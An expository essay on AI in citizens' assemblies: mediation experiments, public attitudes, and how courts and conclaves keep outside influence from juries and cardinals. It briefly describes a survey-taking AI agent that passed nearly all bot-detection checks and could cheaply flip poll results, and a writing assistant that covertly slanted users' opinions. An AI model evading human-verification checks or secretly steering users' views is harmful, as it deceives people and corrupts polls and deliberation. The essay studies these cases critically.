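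The voting rule compares statements in pairs. Suppose five members of the invented assembly on legal rights for AI consider three drafts. One gives rights to systems that can suffer, one forbids cruelty to them but grants no rights, and one offers no protection. Two members prefer the drafts in that order, and two prefer them in the reverse order. The fifth likes the ban on cruelty best and no protection least. A count of first choices would put the ban on cruelty last, with only one. But three of the five members prefer it to rights, and three prefer it to no protection, so the rule selects it.

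In the experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by people acting as mediators, and thought them more impartial. Groups were less divided afterwards. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered most, they found that the simulated vote contributed most. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave the minority more than its share.

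That last result is a counterexample to the worry that AI summaries drop minority views. But how much weight a minority gets depends on the voting rule, which the system's designers choose. An earlier version was tested with several rules, from one that counted everyone equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. How much a majority should give up for a few people is itself a question of value, and the designers answer it for the group unless the organisers let members choose the rule.

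The researchers also ran a "virtual citizens' assembly" with a representative sample of the British public. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the data, describes it as three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Groups of four or five spent about 15 minutes on each question, including whether to try to reduce the number of people in prison. They heard no experts and had no fact-finding stage. The participants also didn't talk to one another, since everything they wrote went to the machine. The exercise was closer to an elaborate poll than to the assemblies that Ireland or France have held.

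### What the 2026 review concludes

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a January 2026 review that shares its lead authors with the Habermas Machine experiments, describes AI mediation as promising but not ready for public decisions. The main promise is scale, because a human mediator can compete with the machine in a group of five but could not combine a thousand written opinions. The review suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and finally those of the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement produced at each level, which would make mistakes easier to find than if a model had processed all the opinions at once.

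When large groups merge in stages, they risk losing concerns that few people at any one table share. If ten residents with the same unusual concern sit at ten different tables, each is a minority of one, and the concern could disappear before the clusters meet, even though the ten would have been a majority at a single table. According to the review, statements meant to satisfy very large groups might also become short and bland.

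The machine's design assumes that people write what they really think. Someone who wanted to stop a compromise could exaggerate her opposition to it so that the machine would predict she ranks it last. Participants in the experiments had little reason to do this because nothing depended on the outcome. The review therefore leaves open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real, and whether trust in the machine would survive a political dispute.

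The review also concedes that the machine leaves out most of what helps people come to trust one another. Removing direct contact can make people more candid, since nobody is there to judge them. But a policy that people support in principle may be hard to carry out if they don't trust each other. According to the review, whether a good outcome requires such trust is still an empirical question. The review treats the machine's statements as proposals that participants can change or reject, so the decision remains theirs.

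### Who would stay away

Participants in these experiments had already agreed to take part, whereas an assembly has to persuade people to come. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 people in Germany how interested they would be in online discussions where either AI or human moderators performed a particular task. The 12 tasks included choosing participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each person saw six tasks, three randomly assigned to AI and three to human moderators.

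When people performed the task, 47.4 percent of answers showed interest in taking part, compared with 40.0 percent when AI performed it. The share expecting a good-quality discussion also fell, from 56.9 to 47.5 percent. Among the 761 respondents who firmly rejected at least one AI version, 45 percent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13 percent said they preferred dealing with people.

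Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarise, organise arguments and combine opinions, which many researchers consider its most promising uses. They were about as comfortable with AI fact-checkers as with human ones. This surprised Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who thought AI was less suited to checking facts than to processing arguments. But the finding fits the view that AI may help with the facts as long as people decide what a discussion means.

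This "AI penalty" was small or absent among people who saw large benefits and few risks in AI, and among those who tended to see AI as humanlike. The questions used to measure this last tendency included whether AI could develop consciousness or a sense of morals. If the organisers of the invented assembly announced that AI would facilitate the discussion, people who already thought AI might be conscious would be more likely than others to accept the invitation, which would skew the assembly towards one side before the discussion began.

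Organisers could correct some of this tilt by selecting members for a balance of attitudes to AI, as some assemblies already do for attitudes to their subject. But the sceptics who attend would still differ in some ways from those who stay at home. When the question is about AI itself, it seems safer to keep AI out of the facilitation, or at least to limit it to tasks such as checking facts. The tilt would matter much less for a question about bus routes.

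The survey was limited to one country in one week of February 2025, and opinions of AI may have changed since. Most respondents had never tried deliberation with AI and were predicting how they would feel about it, while participants who used the Habermas Machine generally liked it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that people deciding whether to accept an invitation usually have no experience of AI in deliberation either. Still, people who say a discussion sounds uninteresting might accept a paid place in an assembly.

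### A trial that separates learning from drafting

A trial at the University of Turku in Finland in April 2026 gave groups much longer to talk than the AI reflector experiment did. Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*, report that 470 students met online in 86 small groups, each with a trained facilitator. In about two hours, every group learned about the use of AI in university studies, asked experts questions, and wrote three recommendations for the university's new rules. An AI agent also answered questions, and a language model helped groups develop their recommendations.

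The event was a randomised experiment as well as a consultation. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues report in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* that the researchers separately varied whether AI helped students learn and whether it helped them combine their views. This produced four kinds of group, with AI used for learning, for combining views, for both or for neither. The comparison is directly relevant to the proposal to let assembly members learn with AI but draft without it. If, for instance, AI improved students' knowledge when used for learning but left them less satisfied with recommendations it had helped to combine, organisers would have a good reason to divide the work that way.

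Kulha and colleagues have not yet published their results on the effects of the language model, but say they will. ECPR, a European association of political scientists, listed the Turku paper for 11 September in its conference programme, *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Democratic Innovations* (2026), alongside another paper about testing a chatbot in a citizens' assembly. The abstract of the Turku paper gives no figures.

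Students rated the event highly. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average agreement was 9.5 that others had treated them with respect and 8.4 that the drafting had been fair. These averages combine groups that used AI in different ways, so they cannot show whether AI helped. The students had also volunteered, and 89 percent said the 80-euro payment was one reason they joined. Payment might also draw some reluctant people into an assembly that used AI, though perhaps not those who distrust AI most.

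### Reasoning after the AI has gone

AI could improve a group's discussion now but weaken its members' reasoning later. Li and colleagues cite several studies that link reliance on AI to people handing over mental work and losing skill. In one, Stadler and colleagues (2024) found that students put less effort into a scientific inquiry when they used language models, but the inquiry was also shallower. Li and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the outcome depends on how people use AI.

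In Li and colleagues' AI reflector experiment, participants who had spent a few minutes with a chatbot then held their discussions without it. They gave fuller justifications than people who had written alone, by 0.27 standard deviations, although this was an exploratory result among many comparisons. So a few minutes with AI did not leave them unable to reason for themselves. By contrast, in the mathematics and reading experiment that DemocracyNext cites in its argument about "deliberative muscles", people did worse once their AI help ended. One difference is that the reflector chatbot mostly asked people to explain their thinking, so they still had to do most of it. But the tasks were also very different, and neither experiment shows what happens after months of use.

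Evidence about groups is especially thin. Ruhr University Bochum's *Powerful with Language* (2026) reports on a review for the OECD by Nikol Rummel and Sebastian Strauß, which found that generative AI has promising potential in small-group learning but that research is still very sparse. A group could lose skills without any test of individuals detecting the loss. For example, if a chatbot always summarises the disagreement, members may each reason as well as before but get worse at working out together what they disagree about.

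The Turku students recommended that AI should support independent thinking in their studies but never replace it, and that courses should include face-to-face discussion and tasks that do not rely on AI. They wanted students to be free to avoid generative AI unless it was central to a course, but thought that simply banning it would not help. These are opinions, not evidence about learning, but the students have to decide every week whether to do the work themselves. An assembly that took the same approach would reserve some sessions for discussion without AI, but would not treat every use of AI as harmful.

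### After the discussion ends

The AI reflector experiment ended with a survey straight after the discussion. By then, participants in the three conditions gave similar answers to most questions about certainty, understanding and sympathy for opponents. Nobody asked them weeks or months later whether they still held their conclusions or could explain them. The lack of a follow-up matters because some of AI's other effects on opinion are known to fade.

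The agreement that the Habermas Machine produces needs a follow-up even more. The 2026 review defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. Someone can therefore honestly endorse a group statement on Saturday without changing her values, and may not defend it when her family asks about it on Sunday. Such agreement is enough for setting an agenda, but it is weaker support for a constitution, which people have to live under long after the conversation ends.

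It is also unclear whether a tool that improves discussion of policy improves reflection on values. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez and colleagues take the research as evidence that AI can ease many problems of deliberation while preserving or improving what makes it valuable. But many of the studies they review rely on measures such as the Discourse Quality Index, which describes how people argue. A group could respectfully give two complete reasons for every claim without ever questioning an assumption that all its members share, while people whose discussion was halting and poorly justified could still come away with a better idea of what matters to them.

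Policy discussion sometimes leads to questions of value, as it did for the participant who saw a conflict between requiring people to contribute and caring for those too ill to work. An experiment comparing AI with human help on questions of value could start with conflicts of this kind. Researchers could ask people to describe two principles they hold and a case where the two conflict. Six months after people had reflected on the case, researchers could ask what they now thought about it and why. The reasons people gave would help show whether those who had changed their minds again had been misled the first time or had kept thinking.

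## Whether an AI-free space can be enforced

An assembly that bans chatbots depends on its members to obey, whereas researchers running an experiment can decide who talks to one. The Catholic Church has long tried to shield cardinals from outside influence while they elect a pope, and courts have long tried to do the same for juries. Their experience suggests that an assembly could keep AI out of its meeting room with ordinary effort, but that any further exclusion would be much harder.

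### Keeping AI out of the room

At the first degree, no AI speaks or drafts in the room, so organisers need to control only one building during sessions. The papal conclave of May 2025 went much further. Its 133 cardinals swore an oath of secrecy, as did the cooks, drivers and other staff who served them. The cardinals gave up their phones and slept inside the Vatican, and church law barred them from reading newspapers, watching television or contacting the outside world. The Vatican also switched off its mobile phone transmitters. These measures kept information from getting in as well as out, whereas the Philadelphia Convention had mainly tried to prevent leaks. The conclave elected Leo XIV on its second day.

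Few assemblies could copy this. The Vatican governs its own territory, and the Church can excommunicate staff who break their oath. In Britain and the United States, the organisers of an ordinary meeting would break the law by jamming phone signals. But they can keep AI from speaking or drafting without such measures, by collecting phones at the door, hiring human note-takers and switching off the automatic summaries in their meeting software.

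Courts are now adopting rules of this kind. In November 2026, a lawyer in an employment case in East St. Louis, Illinois, answered nearly all of the judge's questions by reading a chatbot's replies from his phone. The judge, Nancy Rosenstengel, responded with an order forbidding lawyers and people representing themselves to use AI while presenting an argument or during a trial. She wrote that the court had previously thought this "went without saying", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026). Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, writes that the order targets answers formulated in real time. Lawyers may still prepare with AI beforehand, so the order resembles only the first degree of exclusion.

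Rosenstengel could see the phone, but glasses and earphones that connect to an AI model are harder to notice. Some people need glasses or hearing aids to take part, so an assembly would have to ask what each device does, which is awkward when the device is a medical aid. It could lend members simpler devices, but only if it had planned to before the first weekend.

If members meet online, organisers have no control over the room and can see only each member's face and shoulders, not what else is on the screen. Universities have tried to solve this problem in remote examinations with software that monitors students through their cameras. Such monitoring would be a poor start to a discussion in which people are supposed to speak freely about what they value. An assembly that wants even the first degree of exclusion therefore has a strong reason to meet in person.

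Organisers also need to decide which machines to exclude. Two American court rulings on visitors to juries suggest where to draw the line. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, describes a case in which jurors asked a technician into the jury room to help play a video. A federal appeals court refused to overturn the sentence, even though the law presumes that any private contact with a juror about a pending case does harm. In a New York case, a judge's law clerk talked to deliberating jurors about negligence, fault and some of the facts. New York Appellate Digest's *When the Judge’s Law Clerk Spoke to the Jurors* reports that the appeals court ordered a new trial. By analogy, an AI-free room could allow captioning software but not a chatbot that explains what "legal personality" means. Translation falls between the two because word choice can change an argument.

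### Members at home

The second degree also covers the weeks between meetings. Juries are the nearest precedent, because courts tell jurors not to research a case themselves and then usually let them go home. In Victoria, Australia, a court may let jurors separate once deliberations begin only if each one takes an oath or makes an affirmation, according to a submission published by the High Court of Australia (2026). At the 2019 trial of the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, jurors had their phones whenever they were out of court, and the judge relied on an instruction to avoid news and social media about the case. Fortune (2019) reported that the defence later asked the judge to question all the jurors under oath about what they had read.

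Reports of jurors using chatbots are still rare. In June 2026, as lawyers in Dallas, Georgia, were choosing a jury for a murder trial over a death in 2019, a prospective juror asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others who were waiting. The court clerk told the judge, who held the person in contempt and released the whole group. According to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026), the judge moved the trial to November.

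A juror who tells nobody about using AI would be much harder to catch. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), a commentary for defence lawyers, found no report of a civil verdict overturned because a juror used AI, but suggests that such use may have gone undetected. A court would have to establish which chatbot the juror used, what the juror asked, what it answered and how the answer affected the verdict. The commentary describes chatbots as more dangerous than ordinary searches because a juror who asks about negligence gets a confident answer that may describe another state's law.

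The longer record of jurors searching the internet shows how courts find out, which is mostly by luck or because somebody speaks up.

- In Ireland in May 2026, a juror in a rape trial sent the judge a note about what other jurors had done. The judge discharged the jury after two weeks of trial and four and a half hours of deliberation. Brennan and Grace (2026), in *High Court discharges jury in Carlow rape trial*, report that the court never learned which jurors had done the research.
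- In Cardiff, an usher overheard a juror explaining the law on joint enterprise murder, which he had read about in a newspaper article online. Hello Rayo's *Jail for Cardiff juror who did his own research into murder trial* (2025) says that he went to prison for four months.
- In Canberra in 2022, someone tidying up came across a juror's research. The Conversation's *Lehrmann trial aborted after juror accessed own information* notes that the judge had warned the jury at least 17 times.
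- In Bournemouth in 2023, the foreman told the judge that a juror had researched something overnight, but only after the jury had convicted the defendant. By then, as Yip, in *R v Jason Smith*, explains, the trial judge no longer had any power to act.

Collecting phones does not solve the problem either. Jurors in New Hampshire hand in their phones each morning and get them back when they leave. *Juror's cell phone search in Black Lives Matter case causes mistrial* (Manchester Ink Link) reports that one juror still looked up "provocation" and "aggressor". A note from the jury made the judge suspicious, and he declared a mistrial. Even when a court already suspects a juror, it can fail to establish the facts. In 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a trial judge had not properly questioned a juror accused of outside research (Appellate Law NJ, *Murder Trial Judge Inadequately Addressed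 Juror Misconduct*, 2025).

These cases don't show how often jurors break the rule, because nobody counts the searches that stay secret, but they do show that threats of punishment don't stop everyone. An English court jailed a former police officer for six months for researching a defendant. Feek reports in *Hamilton juror gets $250 fine for doing own research* that a New Zealand court fined a juror $250. An assembly has weaker powers than either court. It could send a member home, but jailing someone for asking a chatbot a question would be absurd, and the threat of prison would discourage people from accepting the invitation.

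An assembly's rule would also be harder to follow than a court's. A juror may not research the case at all, so she doesn't have to work out whether a source used AI. Assembly members may do their own reading, and many organisers hope they will. A member who searches for her country's animal welfare laws may find an AI-written summary above the results, even if she didn't want one. Yong (2026) argues in *At the Edge of Reason*, a law-school article about juries, that the boundary between passive exposure and deliberate misconduct is becoming less clear.

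People misunderstand even the simpler rule. Research led by Cheryl Thomas of University College London found that 23 percent of jurors were unclear about the rules on internet use (*Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rules on internet use*, 2013). Most of them thought they could not use the internet at all, even for email, but some thought they could look up their case as long as it did not influence their judgement. An assembly would do better to forbid a specific act, such as discussing the assembly's question with a chatbot, than to forbid "AI". That rule would also cover the use of AI that has changed people's opinions most in experiments.

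### Briefings and testimony

The third degree keeps AI out of the materials and testimony, so organisers have to know how other people prepared them. English judges faced this question in July 2026 in *R v FGD*, a rape case in which the complainant had used a chatbot to prepare for cross-examination. The trial judge halted the proceedings, but the Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution's appeal. *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the evidence came from a "broad and intrusive" examination of her phone, which an assembly could hardly require of every speaker.

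The Court of Appeal also warned that preparing evidence with AI could amount to witness coaching, which English courts forbid. According to Eastern Eye, the judges feared that a chatbot might reshape an honest witness's memory without anyone intending it, or help a dishonest witness sound better. The first danger applies to assemblies too. Suppose a man who talks to a companion chatbot every day asks another chatbot to help him write his testimony for the assembly on AI rights. The members want to know what the relationship has been like for him, but if the second chatbot has supplied the words for his feelings, neither he nor they can easily tell how much of the account is his.

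Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), an article for Australian lawyers, suggests that firms keep the first draft of any witness statement they tidy with a chatbot. An assembly could ask speakers to keep their first drafts too, or to talk without a script. Neither measure would reveal that a speaker had got an argument from a chatbot, but both would make it harder to present a text that the speaker did not understand.

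Experts would find the rule hardest to keep, because AI is now part of their ordinary work. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* described an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report. Many judges have also used AI. Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) puts the share at more than 60 percent of the 112 federal judges who answered a survey. The researchers had approached 502, and those who replied may not be typical. LawSites' *Should Courts Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 2025 case about a dog left in a hot car, in which two appellate judges on opposite sides openly discussed consulting ChatGPT. Courts are therefore asking jurors to do without a tool that many judges use. They have reasons to treat the two differently, since judges publish their reasoning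 and others can appeal against it. An assembly would still have trouble finding experts whose work involved no AI.

### Detecting AI text

Software for detecting AI writing had a poor early record. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. It caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. In the same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of these essays as AI-written, probably because the writers used simpler and more predictable wording.

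The best detectors have since improved greatly. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that one commercial product made almost no errors on medium-length or longer passages, though others did much worse. An assembly could reasonably use such a tool to sort a large number of public submissions. But if 1,000 people wrote their own submissions and the detector was wrong about 1 percent of them, it would wrongly flag ten people, who would have no easy way to clear themselves unless they had kept their drafts.

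Better detectors would not be enough to enforce the third degree of exclusion, because they examine wording, and this degree is meant to keep out AI's influence on ideas. A detector would flag a refugee who used a chatbot to correct the grammar of her own story but miss an expert who took his whole argument from a chatbot and explained it from memory, even though the expert's case seems much more worrying.

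Organisers who collect opinions online also have to check that their respondents are human. In a November 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent he built to take surveys. It maintained a consistent age, background and personality, remembered its earlier answers, and wrote in a style that suited its supposed education. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of the standard questions researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such answers, costing about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven leading polls before the 2024 American presidential election.

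Those polls were close, so a few answers could change their outcome, and an agent that can pass as one respondent still has to get onto the panel. But an online consultation that anyone may join has even less protection than a commercial panel. An assembly chosen by lottery from a population register is much safer, because organisers know whom they invited and meet them in person. They can be sure that the 100 participants are human, but they can't be sure where the participants got their opinions.

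An alternative is to hold people responsible for the text they present, however it was produced. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, announced on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, advises them to tell people that they are responsible for any AI-generated information they present, as for any other evidence. This is easy to enforce because members can question a speaker on the spot, but it gives up the third degree of exclusion. It protects the members' right to an answer but does not address a slant that many speakers have picked up from the same few models.

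### Living apart

Isolation from AI-shaped media is the only demanding degree of exclusion with a long record of success, at least for short periods. The conclave managed it for two days. American courts occasionally sequester a jury, housing its members in a hotel and controlling what they read and watch. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial was sequestered for 265 days in 1995, and at one point most of its members wore dark clothes to court to protest the removal of some of their guards. Many people could bear eight days, but a parent of young children or someone who runs a shop alone might still have to refuse, which would make the assembly less representative of the public.

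Seclusion also gives power to whoever decides what information gets in. Members of a sequestered assembly would still want newspapers, and staff would have to judge which articles AI had helped to write, with no reliable way to tell. If staff kept out all outside material, the briefing and the invited speakers would be the members' only sources of information on a question that the organisers had framed. This was less of a problem for the cardinals because they already knew a great deal about the Church and had kept their phones during the two weeks of daily meetings before the doors closed.

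Seclusion also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, describes a murder jury that consulted a Ouija board smuggled into its overnight accommodation. Eight weeks with a biased assistant did little to change people's political views, so a better reason to house members together is that they would spend their evenings talking to one another and be less tempted to ask a chatbot about the day's arguments.

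### People who arrive already influenced

The fifth degree requires participants whose views AI has never shaped. A growing number of people would not qualify. According to the National Law Review commentary, half of Americans said in 2026 that they had used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, by the charity JUSTICE, describes people in Britain taking their disputes to chatbots. A survey by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) found that British users increasingly rely on chatbots for personal support and emotional advice, which is closer to reflecting on values than asking for a recipe is. Participants without such experience would be hard to find, and probably older than average.

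They would not be free of AI's influence either, because people learn words and arguments from one another. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development transcribed hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), they report that speakers began to use words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. Some of the talks may have followed AI-written scripts, but the rise also appeared in conversational podcasts, where people mostly speak without a script. Someone who has never used a chatbot can pick up such a word from a podcast and pass it on.

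The spread of words like "delve" doesn't change anyone's values, but experiments on writing come closer to showing an effect on what people express and believe. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural subjects, such as food and festivals, with or without an AI system suggesting how to continue. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans and include less detail specific to their own culture. A person may be able to describe a festival in a foreign style without valuing it any less. But if 100 members of an assembly wrote their opening statements with the same assistant, the assembly would start with statements that expressed a narrower range of views than its members held.

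In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether an AI writing assistant can shift its users' opinions. They had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant whose suggestions secretly supported one side. These people were more likely to take that side in their posts, and their answers to a survey straight afterwards had shifted in the same direction. Because the experimenters designed the slant and the survey was immediate, the study doesn't show that ordinary assistants make people's opinions converge permanently. It does suggest how opinions could converge without anyone trying to persuade.

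No entry rule can undo this, but organisers could estimate how much it matters. On the first morning, they could ask members how they use AI and check whether heavy users' views are more alike than those of other people of the same age and education. If so, the organisers could have the opening speakers cover positions that the heavy users had not considered. This would address the reason for excluding AI, even though the assembly would still not be AI-free.

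### Policing a whole society

A long reflection might last for centuries, so a rule excluding AI would have to bind people who never agreed to it. How hard that would be depends on what the rule forbids. Toby Ord's version mainly excludes superintelligence. Governments could enforce that partly by monitoring the factories that make advanced chips and the large data centres that use them, which are few and hard to hide. Enforcement would get harder if developers found ways to build powerful systems with less computing power. Inspectors would also need access to every major country for as long as the reflection lasted.

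A government would need much more intrusive powers to keep ordinary chatbots out of people's thinking. Small models run on private computers, where nobody else can see the conversations. In *R v FGD*, it took a search of one woman's phone to establish what she had asked. To find out whether a whole population was consulting AI about right and wrong, a government would have to search millions of phones and keep doing so for generations. Officials would probably need to use AI themselves to read what they found.

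Such surveillance would damage the reflection it was meant to protect. People explore unpopular moral ideas more freely when nobody is watching, and a record of everyone's private questions would greatly help a government suppress dissent. The world government that Robin Hanson fears would be even worse if it inspected private thinking, and there seems to be no sign that Ord or William MacAskill would accept such inspection.

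Voluntary communities look more promising. The Amish have kept some technologies out of their lives for more than a century. Each congregation decides what to allow, and baptised members who break the rules may be shunned. People raised Amish choose as adults whether to join, and most do. The system works without searches because neighbours know one another well and banned objects such as cars are easy to see, but a chatbot would be harder to notice. The Amish also rely on the surrounding society for defence and much of their trade. Similarly, a community that gave up AI might need someone else's AI to keep it safe. Paul Christiano has proposed such an arrangement for anyone who wants time to think.

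### When only some people comply

An unenforceable rule can be worse than no rule, because only the people who obey it lose AI's help. At Huntingdon in 2021, a jury deciding whether a punch had broken a man's cheekbone went home for the night split five to seven. The foreman searched online for "How hard is it to break bones?" and the next day passed off what he had found as notes from his work with crash-test dummies. According to the Law Society Gazette, some jurors changed their minds, and the jury reached a unanimous guilty verdict. One juror challenged the foreman, but none of them could check a source he had hidden.

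An invented calculation, which comes from no published study, shows how much may depend on compliance. Let *H* be the harm that AI would do to a deliberation if everyone used it freely, and *B* the help it would give. Let *q* be the share of members who obey a ban. The ban then prevents *q* times the harm and loses *q* times the help. Secret use by the rest adds a cost of 20*q*(1 − *q*), so the net value of the ban is

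*q*(*H* − *B*) − 20*q*(1 − *q*).

The last term grows with the number of pairs in which one member has used AI and the other has not, so it is zero if everybody or nobody obeys and highest when half do. Among 100 members, there are 2,500 such pairs if 50 obey and 900 if 90 do. With *H* = 10 and *B* = 6, the results are as follows.

| Share who comply | Harm prevented minus help lost | Cost of unequal secret use | Net value of the ban |
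|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 | −3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |

With these numbers, the ban is worth having only if more than 80 percent of members obey it. The threshold depends on how much the harm exceeds the help. If *B* were 9, compliance would have to exceed 95 percent, and if AI gave no help at all, 50 percent would be enough. If AI did more good than harm, no level of compliance would justify the ban. The number 20 matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. If it were 5, a ban that only a quarter of members obeyed would still do slightly more good than harm.

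The calculation also assumes that each person who obeys removes an equal share of the harm, which the Huntingdon jury shows is wrong. Eleven of its twelve members apparently kept to the rule, so the formula gives the ban a net value of about 2.1, yet the one who broke it helped turn an even split into a conviction. Secret use may do most damage when it is rare, because nobody expects it. Compliance also probably depends on the formula's other numbers, since people will be more tempted to cheat as AI becomes more useful. The formula also leaves out the cost of enforcement, which can be high. The Law Society Gazette reported that one juror's research during a drugs trial in Liverpool wasted £80,000.

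Organisers would struggle to find out which row of the table described their assembly. Members who had broken the rule might not admit it, but survey researchers have a method for sensitive questions. Each member privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether they used AI. A "yes" therefore does not reveal that a member used AI. If 60 of 100 members said yes, about 50 would have done so because of the coin, so roughly ten of the other 50, or 20 percent, would have used AI. With only 100 people, though, chance could move that estimate by nearly 20 percentage points either way, so the assembly could not tell whether the ban was working well or doing harm.

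Defenders of exclusion can reply that rules do more than catch offenders. Drivers often exceed speed limits, but most would drive faster without them. Under a ban, members know what the others expect, and anyone who is uneasy has a reason to speak. The Irish juror could write to the judge because she knew that her colleagues were doing something wrong. Fellow jurors also told the judge about the former police officer who was sent to prison in the Chester case, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Former Cheshire Police officer jailed for researching a defendant*. An assembly whose members had spent several weekends together might do at least as well as a jury of strangers.

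Norms of this kind would work best if members could admit violations without much fear. 10 News' *'Wheelie Bin' Murder Trial Aborted After Juror's Admission* reports that an Australian judge abandoned a murder trial after a juror admitted to doing his own research, but congratulated him for coming forward. An assembly could be even more lenient because it would not have to start again. A member who had asked a chatbot about the rights of AI systems could hand over the conversation for everyone to read and argue about the next morning. The ban would then be less complete, but members would lose less from one another's lapses. If this halved the harm from unequal use in the calculation, the ban would break even when 60 percent of members obeyed it instead of 80.
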